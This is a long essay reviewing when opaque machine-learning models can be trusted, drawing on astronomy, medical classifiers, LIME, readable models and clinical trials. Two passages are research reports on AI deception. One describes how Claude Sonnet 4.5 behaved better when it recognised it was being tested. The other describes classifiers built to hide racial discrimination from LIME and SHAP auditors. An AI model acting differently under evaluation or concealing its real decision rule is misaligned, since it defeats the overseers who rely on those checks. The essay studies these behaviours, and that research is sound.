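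The EHT team deals with this by comparing the results of several algorithms. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, most of the images showed a ring, but the positions of its bright spots depended on the algorithm. The team accepted the ring and treated the spots as artefacts. None of these algorithms was a deep network. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could add one without having to understand how it works, if it meets certain conditions.

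First, its training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities. They give an example from cosmology of what can happen otherwise. Researchers trained a network to estimate how much matter the universe contains from the properties of a single simulated galaxy, and it was accurate to within about 10%. But a network trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa. Testing on held-out galaxies from the first set could not have revealed the problem.

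Second, researchers should keep track of any bias that their choices introduce. Third, they should test the network where other methods have already produced results. This would be enough for monitoring a black hole that the EHT has already observed at the same level of detail. Beyond such cases, they should believe the network's results only where independent methods agree. Doboszewski and Elder add this condition because astronomers have been overconfident in their models before. In 2014, for example, the team running the BICEP2 telescope announced that it had found signs of gravitational waves from the early universe, but the claim did not hold up.

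### When independent evidence is not independent

The independence requirement is harder to meet than it looks. In 2023, researchers used a machine learning method called PRIMO to produce an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 about twice as sharp as the EHT's 2019 image. PRIMO is easier to inspect than a deep network. It had learned from 30,720 simulated images what black holes might look like, and it used this to fill the gaps in the data.

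PRIMO used the same 2017 observations as the old image, so the new image doesn't independently confirm it. The researchers also based the mass of the simulated black holes partly on an estimate from the earlier EHT analysis. Mass affects the size of the ring, so some of the agreement between the two images was built in. Doboszewski and Elder do note evidence in PRIMO's favour. It could reconstruct simulated images with a variety of shapes, and a version trained on random blobs instead of black holes also worked, though less efficiently. This suggests that the simulations didn't determine the result. But no other method can yet confirm the finest details in the image, which are smaller than the telescope can resolve, so Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on them.

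They would be even more cautious about using PRIMO for Sagittarius A*. The EHT team compared simulations of that black hole with 11 observational constraints, and no simulation satisfied all of them. Scientists don't know whether the mismatch comes from the physics in the simulations, the numerical methods or the measurements. If several imaging methods were trained on these simulations, they could all reproduce the same error.

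A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose two methods each have a 10% chance of producing a ring where there is none. If their errors are independent, both will do so 1% of the time. But if half of each method's errors come from a fault in their shared data that always misleads both, the chance rises to about 5.3%. Adding more methods can't bring it below 5% if they all use the same data.

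Medical evidence has the same problem. If two companies train retinal classifiers on the same photographs, with grades from the same ophthalmologists, both classifiers may repeat those doctors' mistakes. If the same doctors also judged the classifiers, those mistakes would count as correct answers. A test at a second hospital may not help if the classifiers rely on a shortcut that also works there. Checking a sample of patients with a different kind of eye examination would provide better evidence, because a fault in the photographs or the grading would be unlikely to affect that examination in the same way.

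A check can be more or less independent, depending on the error it is meant to catch. The EHT team's 2024 image of the black hole in M87 used observations from 2018, so it checks for faults peculiar to the 2017 data but not for errors in an assumption the team used in both years.

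## Whether trust also requires an explanation

A hospital can test a classifier on its own patients, and check some of the classifier's grades with a different kind of eye examination, without explaining any of them. Many people also want an explanation. Doctors expect a specialist they consult to justify the advice with sound medical principles, and the computer scientist William Swartout argued in 1983 that a program giving such advice should be able to do the same. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London objected that medicine itself often fails to meet this standard, and that patients would suffer if hospitals imposed it on machines.

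### London's case for validation over explanation

London traces the demand for explanations back to Aristotle, who contrasted people who know from experience that chicken is healthy with people who also know why. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge needs a thicker beam because they know nearly all the causes that determine whether it stands. Doctors know far less about the body. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

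When doctors did have a theory, it was sometimes wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A, which researchers expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why they should work.

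London concludes that in medicine, the finding that a treatment works is often more secure than the explanation of why it works. If hospitals chose less accurate models because they were easier to explain, they would miss diagnoses and order needless tests. He would have regulators treat a model more like a drug, approving it for a stated task after tests on varied data and a prospective trial against usual care, and discouraging other uses.

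London also asks what would count as an explanation. If a plausible reason given afterwards is enough, the requirement rules out neither doctors nor opaque models, because both can give one. If a person must be able to work through every step of the calculation, the requirement rules out deep networks, but also most human judgement and some very large linear models.

This is a good argument against a blanket rule. But London's historical examples concern explanations of disease and treatment, not explanations of how a classifier works. If a hospital knows that a classifier responds to the side markers on an X-ray, it can use that knowledge even if nobody understands the disease, and the history of mastectomy is no reason to ignore it. The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard of evidence. Doctors could rely on lithium without knowing its mechanism because they had seen what it did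 for patients, whereas many classifiers have been tested only on held-out data.

### Whether people are any easier to explain

John Zerilli and three colleagues extend the comparison beyond medicine in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Judges, lenders and doctors can give reasons for their decisions, but these may not be the real causes. A lender swayed by an applicant's smart clothes may sincerely cite the applicant's income. In one experiment, researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Most people did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

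Zerilli and colleagues think transparency is valuable, but they object to demanding an account of a machine's inner workings when we ask people only for everyday reasons, stated in terms of beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls describing something in these terms the "intentional stance", and it works for some machines too. Someone playing against a chess computer can often predict its next move by assuming it knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli and colleagues would accept such explanations from decision-making software.

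The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a false reading of the aircraft's angle, which led the control software to push the nose down. An engineer needs to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor, not that the software "believed" the plane was climbing. People can find and correct such a fault more easily in software than in a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think we should hold machines to a higher standard of explanation than people, at least when the burden is reasonable. However, engineers wrote that software, so the crash shows the value of understanding a design that people can read. It doesn't show that anyone could understand a deep network in the same way.

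Another philosopher, Uwe Peters, argues that giving a reason also affects what a person does next. When the people in the face experiment later chose between the same photographs again, they tended to pick the face they had defended instead of the one they had first chosen. A doctor who says she refused a drug because of a patient's weak kidneys is likewise under pressure to treat the next such patient the same way. A separate program that explains a model doesn't affect the model this way. If the program wrongly reports that the model used a defendant's age when it used ethnicity, the model will go on using ethnicity. Peters is right that giving reasons makes people more predictable, but it doesn't make them more accurate, since the people in the experiment became consistent with a choice they had never made.

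Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people may be just as opaque as machines but denies that this settles whether trust in machines requires an explanation. Human minds are broadly alike, they change slowly, and we have observed them for a long time. AI systems change quickly, and they vary much more because developers train them on different data for different goals. Hill is mainly worried about catastrophic decisions and new forms of discrimination, but the point applies to ordinary classifiers too. A hospital knows that a tired radiologist may overlook a faint shadow, but it has no reason to fear that she is basing diagnoses on the lettering on the film, as a classifier might.

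Hill's reply seems the best of the three, but it supports requiring knowledge of how a model fails, and an explanation is only one way to get that knowledge. A classifier that had run unchanged for 20 years while doctors carefully recorded its mistakes would have lost much of this disadvantage.

### The asthma rule

People who argue that models must be readable often cite the pneumonia models that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged the neural networks too risky to use on patients.

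The team discovered the problem through a different model, which it had trained on the same data to produce readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's doctors, when asked about this, considered asthma a serious danger but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often to intensive care, where they did so well that they died less often than other patients. The danger was that hospitals relying on this pattern would send these patients home.

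The researchers knew ways to correct this in a neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. A readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the project's data about 20 years later supported this worry. Besides asthma patients, it gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The earlier rules had not revealed these two patterns.

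London interprets the case differently. He points out that the model correctly predicted how likely patients were to die *given the care they usually received*. The mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed the care. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, and that 8% of other patients die with ordinary treatment. If hospitals put every asthma patient in intensive care, their records will show death rates of 5% for asthma patients and 8% for the others. A perfect model of those records will rank asthma patients as safer, and no test on the same records can reveal that 20% of them would die at home.

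Every patient's outcome depends partly on treatment, so deleting the asthma rule fixes only the most visible error. Deleting it also sets the weight for asthma to zero, which implies that the condition is harmless, and the records contain too few untreated asthma patients to estimate the correct weight.

People who retell the story usually understate how much of this Caruana agrees with. He writes that the same model could suit an insurer forecasting deaths under usual care, and that the problem is in the data. But he thinks people must see what a model has learned to judge whether it suits their purpose.

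Someone could have noticed the problem without a readable model by asking, before training anything, whether deaths among treated patients measure the danger of staying at home. Answering that question takes knowledge of hospitals, not of the model, and it would have cast doubt on the predictions for all patients, not just those with asthma. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem, because the held-out patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data.

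The researchers could also have tested the network by changing "asthma" from no to yes in each patient's record and comparing the predicted risks. The dataset had only 46 inputs, so they could have repeated this for each one and shown the doctors the results. Testing combinations would have taken more work, since 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs. For a network that classifies photographs, nobody has a comparable list of meaningful inputs to change.

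A trial that used the model to choose which patients to send home could also have exposed the danger, but patients might have died in it. The readable rule exposed the danger before anyone was at risk. London is right about what the error was, but reading a model was an easy and safe way to find it, as Caruana argues. The rule that revealed the danger was in a different model from the one it discredited, so the case does not show that the model a hospital finally uses must be readable.

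### How LIME explains a single prediction

If a model is opaque, researchers can try to explain its outputs afterwards with a separate method. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced a well-known one in 2016. They called it LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It doesn't try to describe the whole model. It fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. For a photograph, it works like this:

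1. Divide the photograph into patches and make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Find a formula that adds up a number for each visible patch and matches the recorded outputs as closely as possible, using only a few patches.

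In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the opaque model, the sum runs over the copies z, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g.

Suppose a photograph has two patches, an animal and some snow. The model's output for "wolf" is 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 with only the snow, 0.2 with only the animal and 0.1 with neither. If "snow" and "animal" are 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, the formula 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × animal matches all four outputs. The larger coefficient for snow shows that the model depends mainly on the snow.

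Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people spot a bad model. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed its answers for ten other photographs to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky.

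| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The same students answered both times, and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from students reconsidering their answers. The flaw was also easy to recognise once LIME had highlighted the snow, because snow is obviously background. Testing the classifier on photographs of wolves on grass would also have exposed the flaw.

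### Where such explanations go wrong

A formula that adds up the effects of patches can misdescribe a model that combines them differently. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 when snow, a white sky or both are visible, and 0.1 when neither is, and a photograph contains both. If LIME weights the four possible copies equally, it assigns 0.4 to the snow and 0.4 to the sky. Hiding only the snow would leave the output unchanged because the sky would still be visible, yet the snow's score implies a drop of 0.4. If LIME instead gives almost all the weight to copies with at most one patch hidden, both scores fall to about zero, as if neither patch mattered. A single method can therefore give conflicting explanations of the same output, depending on its settings.

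Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that it is hard to tell which explanation is correct, because researchers usually have no known correct explanation to compare it with. A complete description of the network would be faithful but too complex to understand, and every simplification leaves something out. Schuster and Boge propose two checks. Each explanation method should give consistent explanations for cases that are alike in relevant ways, and different methods should agree. They put consistency first because several methods can agree and all be wrong.

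Someone who wants to hide what a model does can also manipulate the explanations. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed this in 2020 for LIME and for SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the inputs. Both methods test a model on artificial variants of real cases, which often look different from real data. The researchers built classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked artificial. The explanations then described the harmless rule, so an auditor who relied on them would have approved a discriminatory model.

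Even when nobody is trying to deceive users, explanations work less well for people who don't know what to look for. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on planted signals, then checked whether several kinds of explanation would reveal a signal to a user who didn't know about it. The methods were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also suggested that a model used a planted signal when it did not. This test is more realistic than the husky experiment, because a hospital looking for shortcuts rarely knows in advance what they are.

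Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends simplified explanations against some of these complaints. He argues that people can often judge whether a decision is justified from an explanation that gives understandable reasons and lets them predict the system's behaviour, even if it is not faithful to the system's calculations. People can test whether an explanation meets this standard, but the standard may be too weak to expose discrimination. If age and ethnicity are closely related in a set of criminal records, the explanation "the model uses age" will let people predict most outputs of a model that uses ethnicity instead. Their predictions will fail mainly for people whose age and ethnicity don't follow the usual pattern, and those are the cases that would reveal that the model uses ethnicity.

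### Models that are readable from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones instead. She reasoned that if an explanation matched a model exactly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its users may not know which ones. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, cite Rudin's definition of a readable model as one whose form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject.

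The new pneumonia model is an example. It is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions (GA2M), which calculates a risk score as

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a starting value. Each fᵢ is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, changes the score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. Being under 50 lowers the score by about 0.25, for example, and being over 85 raises it by about 0.35. Doctors can look at all 46 of the model's curves and all 10 pairs, and redraw any that seem dangerous.

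Many people assume that such restrictions reduce accuracy. Caruana and colleagues compared several methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives each method's AUC.

| Method | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
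| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct earlier ones) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GA2M did best on pneumonia and nearly matched the best method on the other task. On the same pneumonia data, the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so the GA2M roughly matched them too. Older readable methods lost accuracy. On the project's other dataset, logistic regression was 0.09 behind the neural networks. The accuracy a hospital gives up therefore depends on both the data and the readable method it tries.

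The curves also helped the researchers discover a gap in the data. The heart rate curve was flat from 40 to 120 because the dataset contained no rates in that range. Hospital staff seem to have considered these rates normal and recorded them as zero, the value listed for 91% of patients. The model could still score well on held-out patients, because their records followed the same convention. But in a hospital that records a heart rate of 75 as 75, its predictions would rely on a part of the curve that no data supports.

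These results come from medical records, where each input already means something to a doctor. A curve for the brightness of a single pixel would be useless. Researchers including Rudin have built a system for mammograms that compares parts of a new image with parts of earlier cases. A doctor can see which cases it matched, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar, so only part of the system is readable.

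Choosing a readable model over a clearly more accurate opaque one can do a lot of harm. Suppose a readable retinal classifier caught 90% of severe cases and an opaque one caught 97%. In a programme with 600,000 patients, 3.7% of whom had severe disease, the readable classifier would miss about 1,550 more cases. London's argument is strongest here, provided that the opaque classifier would still catch 97% of severe cases in the clinics that use it.

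Grote and Buchholz argue that the choice between accuracy and readability often becomes easier once people specify where and why they will use a model, because either one model provides both or one option is clearly better for gaining true beliefs. For medicine, *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote 2023) favours models that are readable by design over both post-hoc explanations and reliabilism. Grote thinks opacity matters because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works for new patients and that doctors use it well. The heart rate curve supports the first concern, and is a good reason to try a readable model first and to keep one for comparison even if the hospital ends up using an opaque model.

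### From the model to the world

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even a perfect explanation of an accurate model may leave people ignorant of how the world works. Reliability tests compare a model's outputs with what happened, while faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model reaches its answers in the way that nature produces the outcomes, so improving reliability and faithfulness can't establish that it does.

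The readable pneumonia model shows this. Its predictions are accurate, and its curves describe it exactly because they are the model. The model links asthma to lower risk, yet asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. The doctors could interpret the curve correctly because they knew how hospitals treat asthma patients, and this information was in neither the model nor its score.

Oh and Jin accept that people can be justified in believing a reliable model's predictions without knowing how the phenomenon works. But they argue that an explanation of the model can suggest, but not establish, that a feature it uses is part of the real mechanism. Scientists need other evidence for that, such as an accepted theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Oh and Jin think even a candidate hypothesis needs some outside support, because a faithful explanation doesn't distinguish real causes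 from accidental correlations in the training data that help the model predict.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) gives the example of researchers who trained models to detect type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue, then used several methods to see which parts of the tissue influenced their predictions. Scientists have traditionally focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model relied more on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured distances in the tissue and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

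Oh argues that explanations can contribute to science in this way if researchers acknowledge that they are approximate and test what they suggest. He concedes that the empirical record of post-hoc methods is poor, and cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at working out how a network behaves, although methods designed for a specific question can do much better. In the pancreas study, the evidence for the link with fat cells came from measuring the tissue, so it does not depend on whether the explanations were faithful. The measurements show an association, and further experiments would be needed to find out whether the fat cells contribute to the disease.

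### Looking inside large networks

LIME treats a model as a black box. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's internals and try to work out what the parts do and how they combine to produce an output. If they succeeded completely, they could check what a network relies on without guessing which inputs to change.

Interpretability research is far from explaining how large language models work internally. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its research on the subject, stated that "nobody really knows" how these models work. Earlier that year, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from more than a dozen organisations, catalogued the field's unsolved problems.

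Some teams have since lowered their ambitions. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why his team now prefers work it can test on practical safety problems. He was influenced partly by Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that often recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside the model linked to this recognition. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Its good results had therefore depended partly on recognising the tests, which a tester can't easily discover from outside the model.

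Anthropic's interpretability team has also narrowed its aims. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) writes that the team is moving away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that can pay off within 18 months. Lindsey considers translating a network's internal activity into text more tractable. Lindsey reports that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that the team does not yet think them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

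These translations raise the same questions as LIME's explanations. Someone has to check that the text matches what the network is doing, for instance by changing the internal activity and seeing whether the output changes as the text implies it should. Oh and Jin's argument also applies, since even a detailed account of a network's mechanisms describes the network, not the disease or market it predicts.

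### Faults that explanations have caught

Explanations have helped people find real faults that ordinary accuracy tests missed or could not identify. In most of these cases, an outside test could have found the same fault if someone had thought to run it.

| Fault | What revealed it | An outside test that could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia models treated asthma as protective | A readable model trained on the same data | Changing "asthma" in each patient's record |
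| A pneumonia model had no data on normal heart rates | A curve in a readable model | Checking the range of each input |
| COVID-19 networks relied on side markers | Saliency maps and altered images | Covering or swapping the markers |
| A sexual orientation classifier relied on grooming | Saliency maps | Photographs without makeup and with hair covered |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test | Suppressing internal activity | Comparing tests with ordinary use |

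The COVID-19 networks' failure on X-rays from other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, and the explanations helped identify the problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the outside test in the table is a poor substitute, because people give a system different tasks in ordinary use and rarely check its behaviour as closely.

In each case, someone also had to recognise the finding as a fault, as people with medical knowledge did when they questioned the asthma rule. In a field where nobody knows what a good model should rely on, an explanation is much less likely to reveal a mistake, and experts may reject a correct model because its reasons look strange.

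London is right, then, that a doctor can believe a model's output without an explanation if the model has passed well-designed tests for that task. It is hard to know which tests to run, and explanations are more useful for deciding that than for reassurance. The table lists only successes, and nobody has counted how often developers examined explanations of a faulty model and saw nothing wrong. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that developers can easily miss faults this way, so a hospital should not skip a test because the explanations look sensible.

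## Whether accurate predictions improve decisions

A classifier can pass every test described so far and still leave patients no better off, because doctors may ignore a correct warning, follow a wrong one, or have no effective treatment to offer. A hospital therefore needs separate evidence that the classifier predicts well, that people make better decisions with it, and that patients do better as a result. Studies differ in which of these claims they can support.

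| Kind of study | What researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective accuracy study | Run the model on past cases with known answers | How often the model is right |
| Simulated comparison | Give written or past cases to the model, to people, or to people using the model | Which of them does best on those cases |
| Randomised trial in practice | Assign patients by chance to care with or without the model | Whether decisions improve and, with long enough follow-up, whether patients do better |

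Breast cancer screening has all three kinds of evidence. One measure of its effectiveness is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran a deep learning system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. Two radiologists then assessed whether the system had located each cancer. This kind of study can show that a model would have flagged a cancer that people missed, but not whether a radiologist who saw the flag would have recalled the woman for more tests.

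### The Swedish mammography trial

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women at four sites in Sweden to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. They assigned the women between April 2021 and December 2022.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. A commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to display the marks only after reading the image themselves. The women did not know which group they were in, though the radiologists did.

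| | With AI support | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), needed 44% fewer readings and caused almost the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence that the radiologists made better decisions with the system, although nobody can fully explain its scores.

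The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did.

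The trial did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. The difference was 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women, which could easily be due to chance, and the data were consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless reported a 12% reduction as a finding of the trial.

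Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% (262 of 355) without AI support to 80.5% (338 of 420) with it, and chance is a less likely explanation for that increase. But random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, and doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. Unless that difference is due to chance, screening with AI support either found some cancers earlier than they would otherwise have been found, or found some that would never have caused harm. Both raise sensitivity, but only earlier detection can help patients.

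Hernström and colleagues give some evidence that the extra cancers mattered. Both groups had three lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, but the number of high-grade ones rose from 20 to 32 with AI support. Among invasive cancers, however, the lowest grade rose most, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds could help settle the question, because if AI support mainly finds cancers earlier, the women who received it should have fewer cancers to find next time. None of the trial's published analyses compares deaths from breast cancer.

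The trial also tested radiologists using the software, so its result doesn't support using the software without them. Radiologists had instructions to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women the system put in that category. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the actual 1,110.

It also does not show that other systems would do as well, or that this one would do as well elsewhere. All the women were in one country, the sites used one make of mammography machine, and most of the 16 radiologists had years of screening experience. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German screening programme, found a 17.6% higher detection rate with a different system. This result is encouraging, but the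 German radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI, so the women whose mammograms were read with AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Simulated patients and real users

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a larger advantage over doctors, based on a different kind of evidence. Its system, MAI-DxO, diagnoses a patient step by step. In the benchmark, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, the system starts with a short case summary and then asks questions or orders tests. A "gatekeeper" program answers from the full case report, or makes up a realistic result if the report doesn't contain one. Another program scores the final diagnosis.

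According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These results are strong evidence that MAI-DxO diagnoses written cases better than a general physician working alone. But no doctor used the system to make a decision, and no patient received treatment because of it. A case report also presents the facts in order, while a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. This would test the system on real patients, but it would not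 show whether using it improves patients' health.

People using a model can be much less accurate than the model alone. In a randomised trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford reported in 2025, 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details and did not always adopt a correct suggestion.

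Doctors can also fail to benefit from access to an accurate model. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Newer models may ask users better questions, but testing the models without users can't show whether they do.

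### How doctors and models change

In 2021, Konstantin Genin and Thomas Grote welcomed calls for more randomised trials of medical AI but warned that the results would be harder to interpret than those of drug trials. A pill contains the same chemical during and after a trial, but a model's effect depends on how clinicians use its output, clinicians learn when to rely on it, and developers update it. All three problems arise in the MASAI trial.

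In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, an advantage of about 20%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. For the advantage to reach 29% by the end of the study, screening with AI support must have found roughly 60% more cancers than screening without it among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the system better and come to trust it more. Chance could also explain the increase, because the later figure is based on only about 150 cancers. If learning was the cause, hospitals should expect a smaller benefit when they first introduce the system.

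The developer has also updated the software since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older version to 87.1%. Because the score determines whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, the update changes the procedure that the trial tested. It may well be an improvement, but this comparison doesn't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

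The two versions hardly differed on interval cancers, each giving the highest score to about 45% of them. In MASAI, the number of interval cancers was only 12% lower with AI support, much less of a reduction than the 45% figure might suggest, and even that difference may be due to chance.

Doctors can also rely on a system too much. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right but 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A doctor who reviews a model's outputs is therefore a weaker safeguard than one who reaches a diagnosis independently. In MASAI, hiding Transpara's marks until a radiologist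 had read the image may have reduced this problem, but the radiologists could still see the risk score.

Relying on a system may also weaken doctors' own skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of cases before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

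If the loss of skill is real, it can also distort a trial. In MASAI, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same people worked both with and without AI. If using AI made them worse at reading alone, the standard group would have had worse results than ordinary screening, and the trial would exaggerate AI's benefit. The trial would understate the benefit if using AI taught them to spot subtle cancers on their own. Comparing the two groups can't show whether either happened.

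### Predictions that change what they predict

When people act on a model's predictions, they may change the outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

Imagine a group of patients of whom 40% would return to hospital without extra care. Nurses visit them more often when the predicted risk is higher, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads to enough visits to lower the actual rate by half a point:

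actual rate = 40% − ½ × predicted rate.

If the model predicts 40%, only 20% return. The prediction looks badly wrong, but only because the nurses acted on it. If the developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts 20%, the nurses make fewer visits, and 30% return. After more rounds of retraining, the prediction settles at about 26.7%, where it matches the result. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, meaning that predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a point under certain conditions. If each point of predicted risk instead lowered the actual rate by a full point, the predictions would never settle and would alternate between 40% and 0%.

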